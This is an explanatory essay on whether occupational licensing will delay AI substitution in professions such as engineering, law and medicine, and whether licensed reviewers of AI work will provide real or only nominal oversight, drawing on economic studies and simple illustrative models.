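# Will professional licensing slow AI substitution and shape who supervises AI work?

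## What a professional licence reserves and where AI meets it

A professional licence is the state permission a person needs to practise an occupation lawfully. Doctors, lawyers and pharmacists need one almost everywhere. American states also license barbers and embalmers, and most license electricians. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules assuming that a person would do the work, but AI systems can now do a fair amount of it. This raises two questions that are hard to separate: whether licensing will slow substitution, meaning AI doing work that a client would otherwise have paid a licensed professional to do, and who will check the work that AI does.

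For a small office building in North Carolina, an AI system can calculate the loads on the second floor's steel beams, choose the beams and produce the drawings in an afternoon or less. A licensed engineer must still seal the drawings. The 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, describes the engineer's duties. The engineer must have full professional knowledge and control of the work, including the data that went into the AI model, be able to answer questions about the decisions in the work, and keep records of inputs and outputs. The engineer remains responsible for the work however much of it the AI did.

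Engineers have long sealed work drafted by junior staff, provided they were in "responsible charge" of it. Ethics training from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) lists the duties this involves: direct control and supervision, authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and the burden of proving all this if asked. California's *PE Act*, published by the state's engineering board (BPELSG), defines a subordinate as any person who assists a registered engineer without taking responsible charge. A junior drafter fits that definition. Software is not a person, so the existing arrangement covers AI only by analogy, and regulators are still working out how it applies. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passed on to licensees a position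 statement from NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards, and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

A licence probably binds most tightly where a third party checks for a licensed professional's approval before anything can happen. A pharmacist will not dispense a prescription-only drug until someone with prescribing authority has signed for it, and a building department can reject unsealed drawings. By contrast, people may write their own wills with any software they like, and the authorities step in only when someone drafts wills for others without a licence.

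### What the law reserves, and to whom

A reserved act is a task that only a licence holder may legally perform or approve, such as prescribing a drug or representing a client in court. Reserved acts separate licensed occupations from each other as well as from everyone else. In material for the Senate Judiciary Committee, the economist Morris Kleiner noted that dental hygienists cannot perform certain tasks or open independent offices because the law reserves these for dentists. A licensed practical nurse may not do a task that a legislature or board has assigned to respiratory therapists. A state that wanted to let AI do "medical work" would therefore have to decide on many acts separately.

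Licensing is the strictest of the three ways of regulating occupations that Friedman (1962) distinguishes in *Capitalism and Freedom*. Registration only puts names on an official list, as a city might do with taxi drivers so that a passenger can trace one who steals. Certification confirms that someone has a skill and protects a title, but leaves anyone free to do the work. In most states of Friedman's day, anybody could practise accountancy, but only those who had passed the test could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, a person who does the work without the credential faces a fine or jail. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* uses "certification" differently, to mean a credential from a non-governmental body.) Where the law protects only a title, a company may sell AI-produced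 accounts to anyone as long as it does not claim the title, whereas a licensing requirement makes the sale itself unlawful.

Performing a reserved act without the licence is an offence called unauthorized practice, or, in law, the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). What counts as performing the act is often disputed, especially for software that gives legal information but not advice.

Members of the profession usually dominate the licensing boards that admit and discipline licence holders. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's estimate from the 1950s that 75 percent of American boards consisted entirely of practitioners of the occupation. A board's power over its licensees rests largely on the threat to suspend or revoke their licences, and an AI system has no licence to lose. The board can discipline an engineer who seals a bad AI-produced design, but it has little power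 over the software's maker unless somebody shows that the maker was itself practising engineering.

A company generally cannot hold the licence instead, because occupational licences attach to individual workers, whereas business licences attach to firms (Carollo, Hicks, Karch and Kleiner, *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, 2025). Many states also bar ordinary corporations from practising medicine, and most bar people who are not lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. Engineering rules are looser, and a corporation may sell engineering as long as a licensed engineer is in responsible charge. California applies the same condition to its own state and local governments, and requires at least one such engineer for each branch of the work (LegalFina, *CA Business and Professions Code § 6730.2*). These rules long predate AI, but they may constrain it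 as much as the rules about individual competence do, because the natural seller of AI work is a company, often one with outside investors.

### How much work this covers

About 22 percent of employed Americans hold a government-issued licence, compared with about 5 percent in the 1950s, according to Cramer and Nunn's *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2025). The two figures measure slightly different things. Surveys have asked workers about licences only for the past decade or so. For earlier years, Carollo and colleagues could count only workers in occupations that their state licensed, whether or not each worker held a licence. Their series, which uses one method throughout, rises from about 5 percent in 1950 to over 20 percent, so the growth is real even if the endpoints are rough. Most of the growth came from new laws,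 and the shift of employment towards services added to it.

Licensing varies widely by occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technical workers held a licence in 2025, as did 59.8 percent of people in legal occupations and 48.3 percent in education. The share was 19.1 percent in architecture and engineering, 17.3 percent in business and financial operations, and 6.4 percent in computing and mathematics. Most engineers therefore work without a licence, as do nearly all the people who build AI systems. Any effect of licensing on the pace of substitution will be mainly in medicine, law and teaching, and in the parts of engineering and accounting where a licence holder has to sign off on the work.

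Other countries license workers on a similar scale, though rates vary widely. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combines existing data with new surveys in countries such as Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa. Across 44 countries, it finds a typical rate of about 25 percent, ranging from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. The surveys cover the formal sector and rely on workers to report their own credentials, so the Indian figure in particular is hard to interpret. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, is hesitant about such comparisons for that reason, but notes from the same data that the United States licenses a considerably larger share of its workforce than Britain, France, Italy or Sweden, and a smaller share than Germany or Japan.

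Once a state licenses an occupation, it tends to keep the licence. Cramer and Nunn found that from 1950 to 2020, an occupation that a state licensed in one year was still licensed the next year 99.9 percent of the time. If that rate held, about 98 in 100 licences would survive two decades. Certification and registration are much less stable, and Carollo and colleagues found that licences eventually replaced more than half of them. A legislature can also weaken a licence without repealing it, by removing individual acts from those it reserves, and these counts would not include such changes.

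### Why licences exist

Economists have two classic explanations of licensing, and they give quite different reasons to keep a licensed person between AI and the public.

One reason for licensing is consumer protection. George Akerlof's *Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described what happens when buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. As a simple example in the same spirit, suppose practitioners vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, a practitioner of quality *q* will not work for less than *q* dollars, and clients value the work at 1.5*q* dollars. Every practitioner could agree on a price with a client that leaves both better off. But clients see only the price. At a price *p*, practitioners with quality above *p* stay out, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a client. Because this is less than the price at any *p*, clients won't buy and the market collapses.

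If the state excludes everyone below quality 34, all the remaining practitioners will work at a price of 100 dollars. Their average quality is 67, and clients value the work at just over 100 dollars, so trade resumes. Akerlof named the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce this kind of uncertainty, along with guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants.

A floor can also be set too high. If it rises to 80 in the same example, clients will pay up to 135 dollars, which benefits the practitioners who clear it but shuts out everyone between 34 and 80, whose work clients would have been glad to buy. Hayne Leland (1979), who worked out the theory of minimum quality standards, showed that they raise welfare in some cases but that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade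 Commission, accepted that markets with a lemons problem are common but denied that the problem alone justifies a licence. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen find that in their model a minimum standard shrinks the supply of skill and leaves people worse off overall.

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, shifted attention from who enters a profession to how carefully its members work. Shapiro treats licensing as a compulsory minimum of training, which gives professionals less reason to skimp where clients cannot see the effort. Clients who care a lot about quality gain, and those who would have settled for something cheaper lose. Licensing may raise the total gains from trade when clients cannot see how well trained sellers are, but when they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better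 off. Buyers who could look up reliable error rates for an AI system would likewise have less need of a licence as a signal. Few patients or litigants can do so today, though, and an average error rate is not much help to someone whose case is unusual.

The rival explanation is that licences protect the people who hold them. Friedman observed that the demand for a new licence hardly ever comes from customers whom the trade has cheated. It comes from the trade. Barbers care intensely about the rules of barbering, while their customers give the matter a few minutes a month, so barbers turn up at the legislature and customers do not. Friedman also had an answer to the consumer-protection argument. If the trouble is that clients lack information, certification supplies it, and clients who still prefer someone uncertified have made their own choice. The exception Friedman took seriously was harm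 to third parties, such as an incompetent physician who sets off an epidemic. (A beam that falls on a passer-by would seem to belong here too.)

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, generalised this into the hypothesis that every occupation with enough political power will seek to control entry. A licence controls entry well because practising without one is a crime. Stigler tested the hypothesis on the dates at which states first licensed various occupations. Larger and more urban occupations tended to be licensed sooner, but more than half the estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. His finding that members of licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which have both the motive and the organisation to resist licensing, is perhaps more useful here. Hospitals, insurers and software companies would have the same motive and organisation now.

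The best evidence on the dispute comes from Carollo and colleagues, who assembled licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, and it supports both sides. Occupations whose errors do more harm to consumers are more likely to need a licence, and states tended to regulate them earlier. But in nine large occupations, the chance of regulation also rose by over 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association, and trades that faced more competition from immigrants were more likely to become regulated. AI also suddenly increases the supply of competing work, but the comparison is loose because these professions already have their licences, and the fight would be over widening or defending them.

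When a profession insists that a licensed person approve AI's work, the rule may both improve safety and protect the profession's income, so neither argument can be presumed to be a pretext.

### Three outcomes and four tests

As AI becomes able to do the work, licensing rules could lead to three quite different results.

**Delay** occurs when licence holders keep doing the reserved work, or control it so closely that AI saves them only part of the time it could. Substitution then happens more slowly than the technology would allow.

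Under **nominal oversight**, AI does the work and a licensed reviewer signs it. A licensed reviewer is a licence holder whose approval the law requires before the work takes effect. The approval meets the legal requirement but is too quick or uninformed to catch most errors.

**Erosion** happens when the requirement for a licensed professional itself weakens, either because legislatures, courts or boards let AI perform the reserved act without a reviewer, or because clients get what they need from software and the authorities do not stop them.

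You can't tell from the statutes alone which of these is happening. In the office-building case, the same North Carolina rule could be in force whether an engineer spends two days on each set of AI drawings or seals thirty sets in a morning. Sealing thirty sets in a morning would break the rule, but someone would have to find out. The outcome can also differ by profession. Licensing could keep delaying substitution in surgery while its hold on tax advice erodes. A rule that delays substitution at first may also come to provide only nominal oversight as the volume of AI work grows and fees fall.

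The outcomes also differ in what they do for the person relying on the work, and that is easy to lose sight of in an argument about jobs. Four tests help in judging any arrangement for checking AI's output:

- **Detection.** Can the reviewer find the errors, given their skill, the information in front of them and the time they have?
- **Rejection.** Is the reviewer free to refuse or change the work, without a penalty that makes refusal unrealistic?
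- **Accountability.** Does the reviewer answer for what they miss, through discipline, liability or loss of the licence?
- **Independence.** Can the reviewer judge the work apart from the interests of whoever profits from its approval?

Review that passes the first three is effective oversight. The fourth bears on whether it stays effective once money is at stake.

The North Carolina duties closely match the first three. Knowing the work and its inputs helps with detection, the duties explicitly include the authority to reject, and the engineer accepts full responsibility. None of the duties concerns who pays the engineer. An engineer employed by the company that sells the AI drawings could meet them all and still know that the company earns nothing from a refusal. The rules that keep companies from practising medicine or owning law firms come closest to addressing this, and they are among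 the rules an AI company would most like to see removed.

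## The case that licensing will delay substitution

The most detailed case for delay concerns law. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will get much better at legal tasks, but they still expect that clients will not, by default, get the results they want for less money. They attribute this to three bottlenecks, of which only the first is a matter of licensing: the rules on who may practise, the adversarial structure of American law, and the speed at which people make decisions.

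Debt collection shows how practice rules can keep a useful tool off the market. Between 1993 and 2013, the number of debt collection lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million to about 4 million. More than 70 percent of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims are meritless and responding is not complicated. New York offers a tick-box form, but one box asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", roughly the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. An AI system could explain the term in a sentence, but an organisation that offered such a tool would risk a charge of unauthorized practice. The status of AI under these rules is unclear, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out an injunction protecting volunteers who gave similar help. Much of the harm comes from this uncertainty, because a provider whose users cannot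 afford to pay has no way to recoup the cost of the legal risk and may not offer the tool.

Ownership rules also raise the price of legal services, though less visibly. Curl and colleagues cite 2017 data in which lawyers did billable work for 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. Clients paid $260 an hour on average, and lawyers effectively received $25 to $40. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield blames rules that make lawyers own and finance their own practices, and argues that large companies with central billing and marketing could offer legal services at $30 to $50 an hour. Curl and colleagues concede that AI might cut costs here without doing any legal work, since tasks such as invoicing don't require a licence.

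The adversarial bottleneck would survive even if states abolished every practice rule. Clients pay for outcomes, such as a favourable settlement, that often depend on doing better than the other side. If both sides can produce motions and document requests at a tenth of the cost, both may produce ten times as many. Curl and colleagues point to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but digitisation also gave lawyers far more material to demand and to overwhelm each other with. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. These figures don't prove that digitisation raised costs, and Curl and colleagues say that the evidence on discovery is thin.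 The argument also does not apply to work without an opponent, such as planning an estate.

The last bottleneck is human attention. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will multiply the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges would then have to take longer, delegate more or restrict access to court. A company whose AI drafts fifty perfect contract provisions still needs someone to understand what it is committing to. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the need for human involvement here is a normative position, not an empirical claim. Someone who would let software decide a small debt case will not see a bottleneck.

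The adversarial and attention bottlenecks explain why cheap legal work might not produce cheap justice, but they do much less to protect lawyers from substitution. Two companies could keep escalating a dispute with AI on both sides and hardly any lawyers. If delay means that licensed people keep the work, it depends mostly on the practice rules and will last only as long as states keep them.

### Why licences last

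States have seldom chosen to abolish a licence. Carollo and colleagues find that fewer than 5 percent of the licensing policies in their records ended in permanent repeal, and legislatures enacted only a fraction of those repeals. Courts struck down some licences, and others lapsed under sunset clauses, which are expiry dates written into the statute. Many of the repeals came after the trade had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers.

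Incentives explain much of this. Most licensing statutes exempt at least some existing practitioners from the new requirements, so the people who lobby for a licence bear less of the burden than later entrants. In Carollo and colleagues' model, this gap leads an association to want more regulation than is good for the public. After a few decades, almost everyone in the occupation has met the full requirements and would lose if others could enter without them. But professions do not always want this protection. The American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states.

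The reasons states adopt licences have changed. Before 1940, doubling the number of practitioners in an occupation raised the chance that a state would regulate it in a given year by about 0.66 percentage points, against an average of 1.92%. Since 1980, party control has predicted adoption better, with unified Democratic governments more likely to regulate and unified Republican ones less likely. States have copied their neighbours in every period. Exemptions for AI might spread in the same way, but there have been too few repeals to tell.

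States also tend to license new occupations late. About 60 percent of the policy changes of the past 30 years concerned occupations that did not exist in 1950. If AI creates new jobs, such as auditing AI systems, states will probably leave them unlicensed for years while the old professions keep their exclusive legal right to perform certain tasks.

Some evidence suggests that licences protect the people who hold them. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from the fact that unlicensed workers cannot legally replace licensed ones, but licensed workers may take unlicensed jobs. The paper uses differences between state licensing laws to compare the two groups before and after a recession, controlling for ability. It finds that licensing reduced the rise in unemployment by 0.82 percentage points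 in the COVID-19 recession and by 1.11 points in the Great Recession.

The same asymmetry applies to AI, since software may not perform the reserved act but the licence holder may use software. A licence therefore protects professionals well against outsiders who want their jobs but poorly against falling demand, as horseshoers found when their customers bought cars. AI can reduce demand for professionals by letting each of them do more. The persistence record also ends in 2020, before a machine could draft a competent contract or work through a diagnosis. It shows how well licences have survived ordinary political pressure, but AI may bring a different kind of pressure.

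### Risk as well as capability

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, extend the case for delay to the whole labour market. They assume that companies will hold AI back from work it can do if a mistake could injure someone or land the company in court.

They start from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and break 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four open-weight language models then score each activity for feasibility, from 0 (a human has to do it) to 3 (a language model can do it unaided), and for the consequences of failure, from 1 (an easily fixed typo) to 5 (a death, for example). A fixed rule converts the two scores into an automation index, which Gao and Huang define as the probability that AI will take over the activity completely within one to three years:

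| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task gets the score of its least automatable activity, and each occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 occupations, or 4.4 percent, score 0.6 or more. Data scientists score highest at 0.71, just ahead of editors. Another 408 occupations score between 0.3 and 0.6, and 474, just over half, score below 0.3, including oral surgeons at zero.

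These results cannot show that risk holds AI back, because Gao and Huang built that assumption into the scores. They chose the 0.3 cap and the zero themselves, and describe the values as heuristic. The scoring instructions also list losing a licence, alongside death and bankruptcy, as an example of the highest risk, so any activity that a model thought could lead to someone losing a licence would score zero. Looser and stricter caps hardly changed the ranking of occupations (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98), but they did change the size of the scores, which a forecast of delay needs. Most of the lowest-scoring occupations are manual jobs such as dishwashing and cement finishing, which score low mainly because the work is physical, not because of any licence. The four models are also small and date from 2024, and Gao and Huang expect the feasibility scores to need redoing within six to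 twelve months.

The more useful evidence comes from 31 experts whom Gao and Huang asked to score 100 of the activities. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most about risk, experts in law, ethics and management rated the risk at 2.86 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. In interviews, the managers said that facing litigation differs in kind from losing money. The panel was small, and it rated risk, not whether it would deploy the AI. Still, the ratings and interviews fit the idea that people who are accountable for errors are more cautious than one would expect from a capability score.

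Claims about jobs depend on how a study combines activity scores into a task score. Gao and Huang give the example of a task with five activities, four of which AI can do perfectly and one of which it must not do. The average score would be 0.8, but their rule gives the task zero because it still needs a human. That is correct if the question is whether AI can do the task alone. But if the five activities take equal time, AI has removed four fifths of the human's work on the task.

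### How much work a reserved share preserves

A simple model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what happens to professional work in such a case. Suppose the law reserves a share *s* of the time that a job used to take, and AI does the rest at negligible cost. Wages stay fixed, and the price follows the cost, so the price falls to *s* times its old level. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, meaning roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Clients then buy *s*^(−*e*) times as much of the service. Each unit needs only *s* times as many hours, so total professional hours change by a factor of

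*s* × *s*^(−*e*) = *s*^(1−*e*).

For example, a practice that handles 100 matters a year, at ten hours and $2,000 each, works 1,000 hours. If *s* is 0.3, each matter takes three hours and costs $600. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the practice gets about 183 matters and works 548 hours, a fall of about 45 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it gets about 609 matters and works 1,826 hours, a rise of about 83 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, hours do not change.

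In both cases, the licence stops AI from fully replacing the professional, as defenders of licensing would want, and keeps the price from falling below 30 percent of its old level, however good the AI becomes. But whether the jobs survive depends on the clients, and licensing can still leave nearly half the profession without work.

A profession might therefore misjudge its own interest in widening what the law reserves for it. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, raising the reserved share from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the fall in hours from 45 percent to 23 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same change cuts the gain in hours from 83 percent to 29 percent, because the higher price turns clients away.

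The price elasticity of demand probably varies a lot even within law. The debt defendants who never respond suggest a large unmet need for low-priced legal help, although some of them could not pay even $600. A company fighting a takeover will not fight more takeovers because lawyers cost less, but it may well spend the savings on more motions. In this model, the escalation that Curl and colleagues describe has the same effect as a higher elasticity. It helps sustain lawyers' hours, as long as each additional motion still needs some of a lawyer's time.

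The weakest assumptions are that wages stay fixed and that the price falls. If demand for hours rose by 83 percent, the profession could not quickly train enough new members, so wages would rise and the price would fall by less. If professionals faced so little competition that they could keep the old price, clients would buy no more than before. Hours would then fall by the full 70 percent, and the remaining practitioners would do very well financially. Licensing makes this outcome more likely because it limits entry to the profession.

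Licensing would also make it harder for people displaced from other work to enter licensed occupations. The R Street Institute, a think tank that argues for deregulation, cites research on industrial robots in which looser licensing could offset more than 90 percent of the harm automation did to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder.

### Do licensed workers use AI less?

If licensing delays substitution, licensed workers should use AI less than unlicensed workers who do similar work. No study appears to have isolated that effect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw a list of the ten most important activities for their occupation and reported which they did and which generative AI regularly helped with. By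 May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use they would predict from "exposure scores", which are ratings of how much language models could speed up each kind of work. Some of the largest gaps involve licensed professions:

| Task or occupation | Actual use (%) | Predicted use (%) | Does a licence usually apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
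| Prescribing treatments or devices | 4.9 | 25.5 | Yes |
| Evaluating patients' conditions or treatments | 4.2 | 17.9 | Often |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1 | 27.8 | Not to the research itself |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 | 38.6 | Yes |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8 | 61.0 | No |
| Bank tellers | 18.1 | 51.8 | No |

The rows on prescribing and legal research fit the delay argument. Workers rarely use AI for prescribing, which is reserved for licence holders, but often use it for legal research, which anybody may do. Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may hold back AI use in the medical tasks. But medical secretaries and bank tellers, who hold no licence, also use far less AI than predicted, perhaps because they handle confidential data and follow standard procedures. Special education teachers, who need a licence, use far more than predicted.

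Licensing laws generally leave doctors free to consult software before writing a prescription, so they cannot directly explain why so few do. Liability, hospital rules or a lack of suitable tools might. Occupation explains less than 20 percent of the variation in which workers use AI, so people with the same job, and usually the same licence, often differ in whether they use it.

The survey also measures AI use rather than substitution. A lawyer who uses AI for research may still bill the same hours, and a survey of lawyers misses clients who ask a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer. The R Street Institute argues that licensing could also slow AI by discouraging the start-ups that bring in new technology. The research it relies on finds that strict licensing reduces entrepreneurship but does not compare AI adoption under strict and loose rules.

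A better test would compare the same occupation in states that license it and states that do not, as the recession study did. It would need a much larger sample than Bick and colleagues had, since 13,920 workers spread over hundreds of occupations and 50 states leave very few in each group. It also could not cover doctors or lawyers, the professions that matter most to the argument, because every state licenses them.

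### What the final signature protects

The most serious objection to the case for delay is that a licence may protect only the final approval, and so barely delay substitution. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that licensing rules still require the professional's approval but do not define what the credential certifies when the substance of the work came from elsewhere. If an engineer can lawfully spend five minutes signing a design that used to take ten hours, the reserved share is about 0.008 rather than 0.3. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, professional hours would then fall by 91 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5 they would rise elevenfold, but only if the profession found more than 1,300 times as many clients, which is not credible.

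The usual reply is that liability reserves a much larger share of the work for licensed professionals than the statute does. Someone responsible for a whole design, as engineers in North Carolina are, has a reason to check all of it. Gao and Huang expect a similar shift, in which workers stop producing and become reviewers who bear the liability, and they suggest that wages may come to reward bearing that risk. Insurers could extend the licence's reach further by refusing to cover AI work that nobody had reviewed. That is plausible but conjectural, and Gao and Huang leave it to later work to calibrate their caps against insurance settlement data.

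The liability reply weakens as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose one AI design in 1,000 contains an error that would cost the engineer $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000 per design, so a review that takes $1,500 of the engineer's time and catches nine errors in ten is worth doing. If the error rate falls to one in 20,000, the expected loss is $100, which does not justify even an hour of review. Even a careful and honest engineer who considered only the money would therefore review less as the AI improved, without any change in the law.

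Clients could still sue for negligence if states abolished licensing, and some reformers whom Curl and colleagues discuss would rely on such suits to police non-lawyers and AI systems. A software company could also promise to pay for its own product's errors, which would remove much of the reason to hire a reviewer. Licensing adds a penalty that professionals cannot pass on, because an insurer or employer can pay damages but cannot restore a revoked licence. The threat of losing a licence gives reviewers a reason to check more carefully than financial liability alone would justify, provided that boards do revoke licences for careless approval.

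## The case that professionals will become nominal overseers

The case that professionals will become nominal overseers rests largely on the fact that a licensing board can see the seal on a set of drawings but not how long the engineer spent reviewing them. The law still requires a licensed person's approval, but AI makes the drafting almost free, and licence holders who compete for work cut their main remaining cost, the time they spend checking.

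Before AI, professionals did much of their checking as they drafted. An engineer who spent ten hours designing a floor learned where the loads went and which beam was marginal. At $300 an hour, the design cost $3,000, and an engineer who skipped a final half-hour check could undercut a careful rival by only 5 percent. If AI produces the same drawings for free, understanding them becomes a separate job that somebody has to pay for. At the same hourly rate, a thirty-minute review would cost $150 and a five-minute review $25. Both would come with the same seal, and few clients could tell the difference.

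*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* describes a version of this in which prices do not fall. It argues that AI has made competent-looking judgment abundant, while the cost of checking a judgment has fallen much more slowly than the cost of producing one. The limited supply of licence holders keeps the price of approved work up while the cost of producing it collapses, and the paper predicts that the resulting profits will be politically unstable. High prices would leave plenty of money for careful review, but licence holders would have little reason to do it because the client pays for the signature either way.

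Governments may also cut review time on purpose, as Utah does in stages in its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

### How long a reviewer would choose to look

A reviewer who cares only about money will check less as the AI improves. A made-up model illustrates how much less, and how this affects the number of errors that get through. Suppose a share *q* of AI-produced files contain an error. A reviewer who spends *m* minutes on a file with an error catches the error with probability 1 − exp(−*km*), where *k* measures how easy errors are to spot. If *k* is 0.1, the reviewer catches half the errors by spending seven minutes on each file, and nine in ten by spending 23 minutes.

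Each minute costs the reviewer *w* dollars. A missed error does *L* dollars of damage, and the reviewer bears a fraction λ of that on average. The fraction may be small, because many errors never come to light, many victims never sue, and an employer or insurer often pays when they do. The reviewer's expected cost per file is therefore

*wm* + *q* × exp(−*km*) × λ*L*.

One more minute of review costs *w* and lowers the expected penalty by *qk*λ*L* × exp(−*km*). The reviewer does best to stop when the two are equal, at

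*m* = (1/*k*) × ln(*qk*λ*L*/*w*),

or not to start at all if that number is negative. The table uses *w* = $5, *k* = 0.1 and *L* = $20,000.

| Files with an error (*q*) | Reviewer's share of the loss (λ) | Review time | Files that go out wrong | Expected damage per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 14 minutes | 5% | $1,000 |
| 5% | 5% | None | 5% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 5% | None | 1% | $200 |
| 5% | 100% | 30 minutes | 0.25% | $50 |
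| 1% | 100% | 14 minutes | 0.25% | $50 |

Between the first row and the second, the AI becomes four times as reliable, but the client is no better off. The reviewer takes the whole gain by saving about $69 worth of time per file. Whatever the numbers, as long as the reviewer does any reviewing, the share of files that go out wrong equals *w*/(*k*λ*L*), which does not depend on *q*. Better AI therefore shortens the review without changing the final error rate. Once review time reaches zero, the reviewer contributes only a signature, and clients get the full benefit of any further improvement.

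Liability has a much larger effect. If 5 percent of files contain an error and the reviewer bears the whole loss, errors cost an average of $1,000 per file without review. Thirty minutes of review costs $150 and reduces the loss from errors to $50, for a total of $200. Careful review is therefore worth paying for when everyone's losses are counted. But a reviewer who bears only 5 percent of the loss would spend $150 of time to cut an expected penalty from $50 to $2.50.

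The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make it too optimistic. It holds *k* fixed, but AI developers will probably eliminate the obvious mistakes first and leave the subtle ones. If *k* falls to 0.05 in the case in the first row, the reviewer still spends 14 minutes, but 10 percent of files go out wrong. The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. People infer it from experience, and even when one file in twenty contains an error, twenty files in a row will be clean more than a third of the time. Some reviewers would conclude that the AI had stopped making mistakes. Reviewers can also introduce errors by "correcting" something that was right.

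Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. An AI system may repeat one mistake across thousands of files, which does more damage but makes it more likely that somebody will notice and trace it to the people who signed. The reviewer in the model also cares only about money and has no licence to lose. Nobody has good estimates of the two parameters that matter most, *k* and λ. Researchers can estimate *k* by giving licensed professionals files with known errors, but λ is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens to mistakes, most of which stay hidden.

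### Blame without control

In the model, reviewers are more careful when they bear a larger share of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) describes people who are blamed for failures they had little control over. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the legal and moral blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

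One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so control passed to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One pulled the nose up and stalled the plane, and the controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

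In the model, this position corresponds to errors that are very hard to spot. Suppose *k* is 0.01, the reviewer bears the whole loss, and 5 percent of files contain an error. The reviewer then does best to spend 69 minutes on each file, and half the errors still get through. The time costs about $350 and the expected damages are $500, so a sensible professional would not sign for less than about $850, more than half of which is an insurance premium. Making reviewers liable for errors they cannot easily spot compensates the victims if the reviewer can pay, but it does much less to prevent the errors.

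The comparison with aviation is limited because the Air France pilots had about four minutes to respond, while an engineer or a lawyer can usually take another day over a file or refuse to sign it. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer overall. A system can therefore be unfair to its operators and still benefit the public, and this might be true of a system in which licensed reviewers take the blame for an AI's rare mistakes.

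The comparison with pilots may hold better for lack of practice. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires engineers who use AI to be able to reproduce its output independently, and tells them not to use it on projects where they lack established competence. Today's engineers mostly learned by doing the calculations. Engineers who spend their first ten years approving AI calculations may find the requirement harder to meet, and the licensing exam they passed before those ten years will not show whether they have lost the skill.

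In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) is more concerned with how human approval affects the system as a whole. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do the checking these policies expect. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or other evidence should lead one to reject it. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

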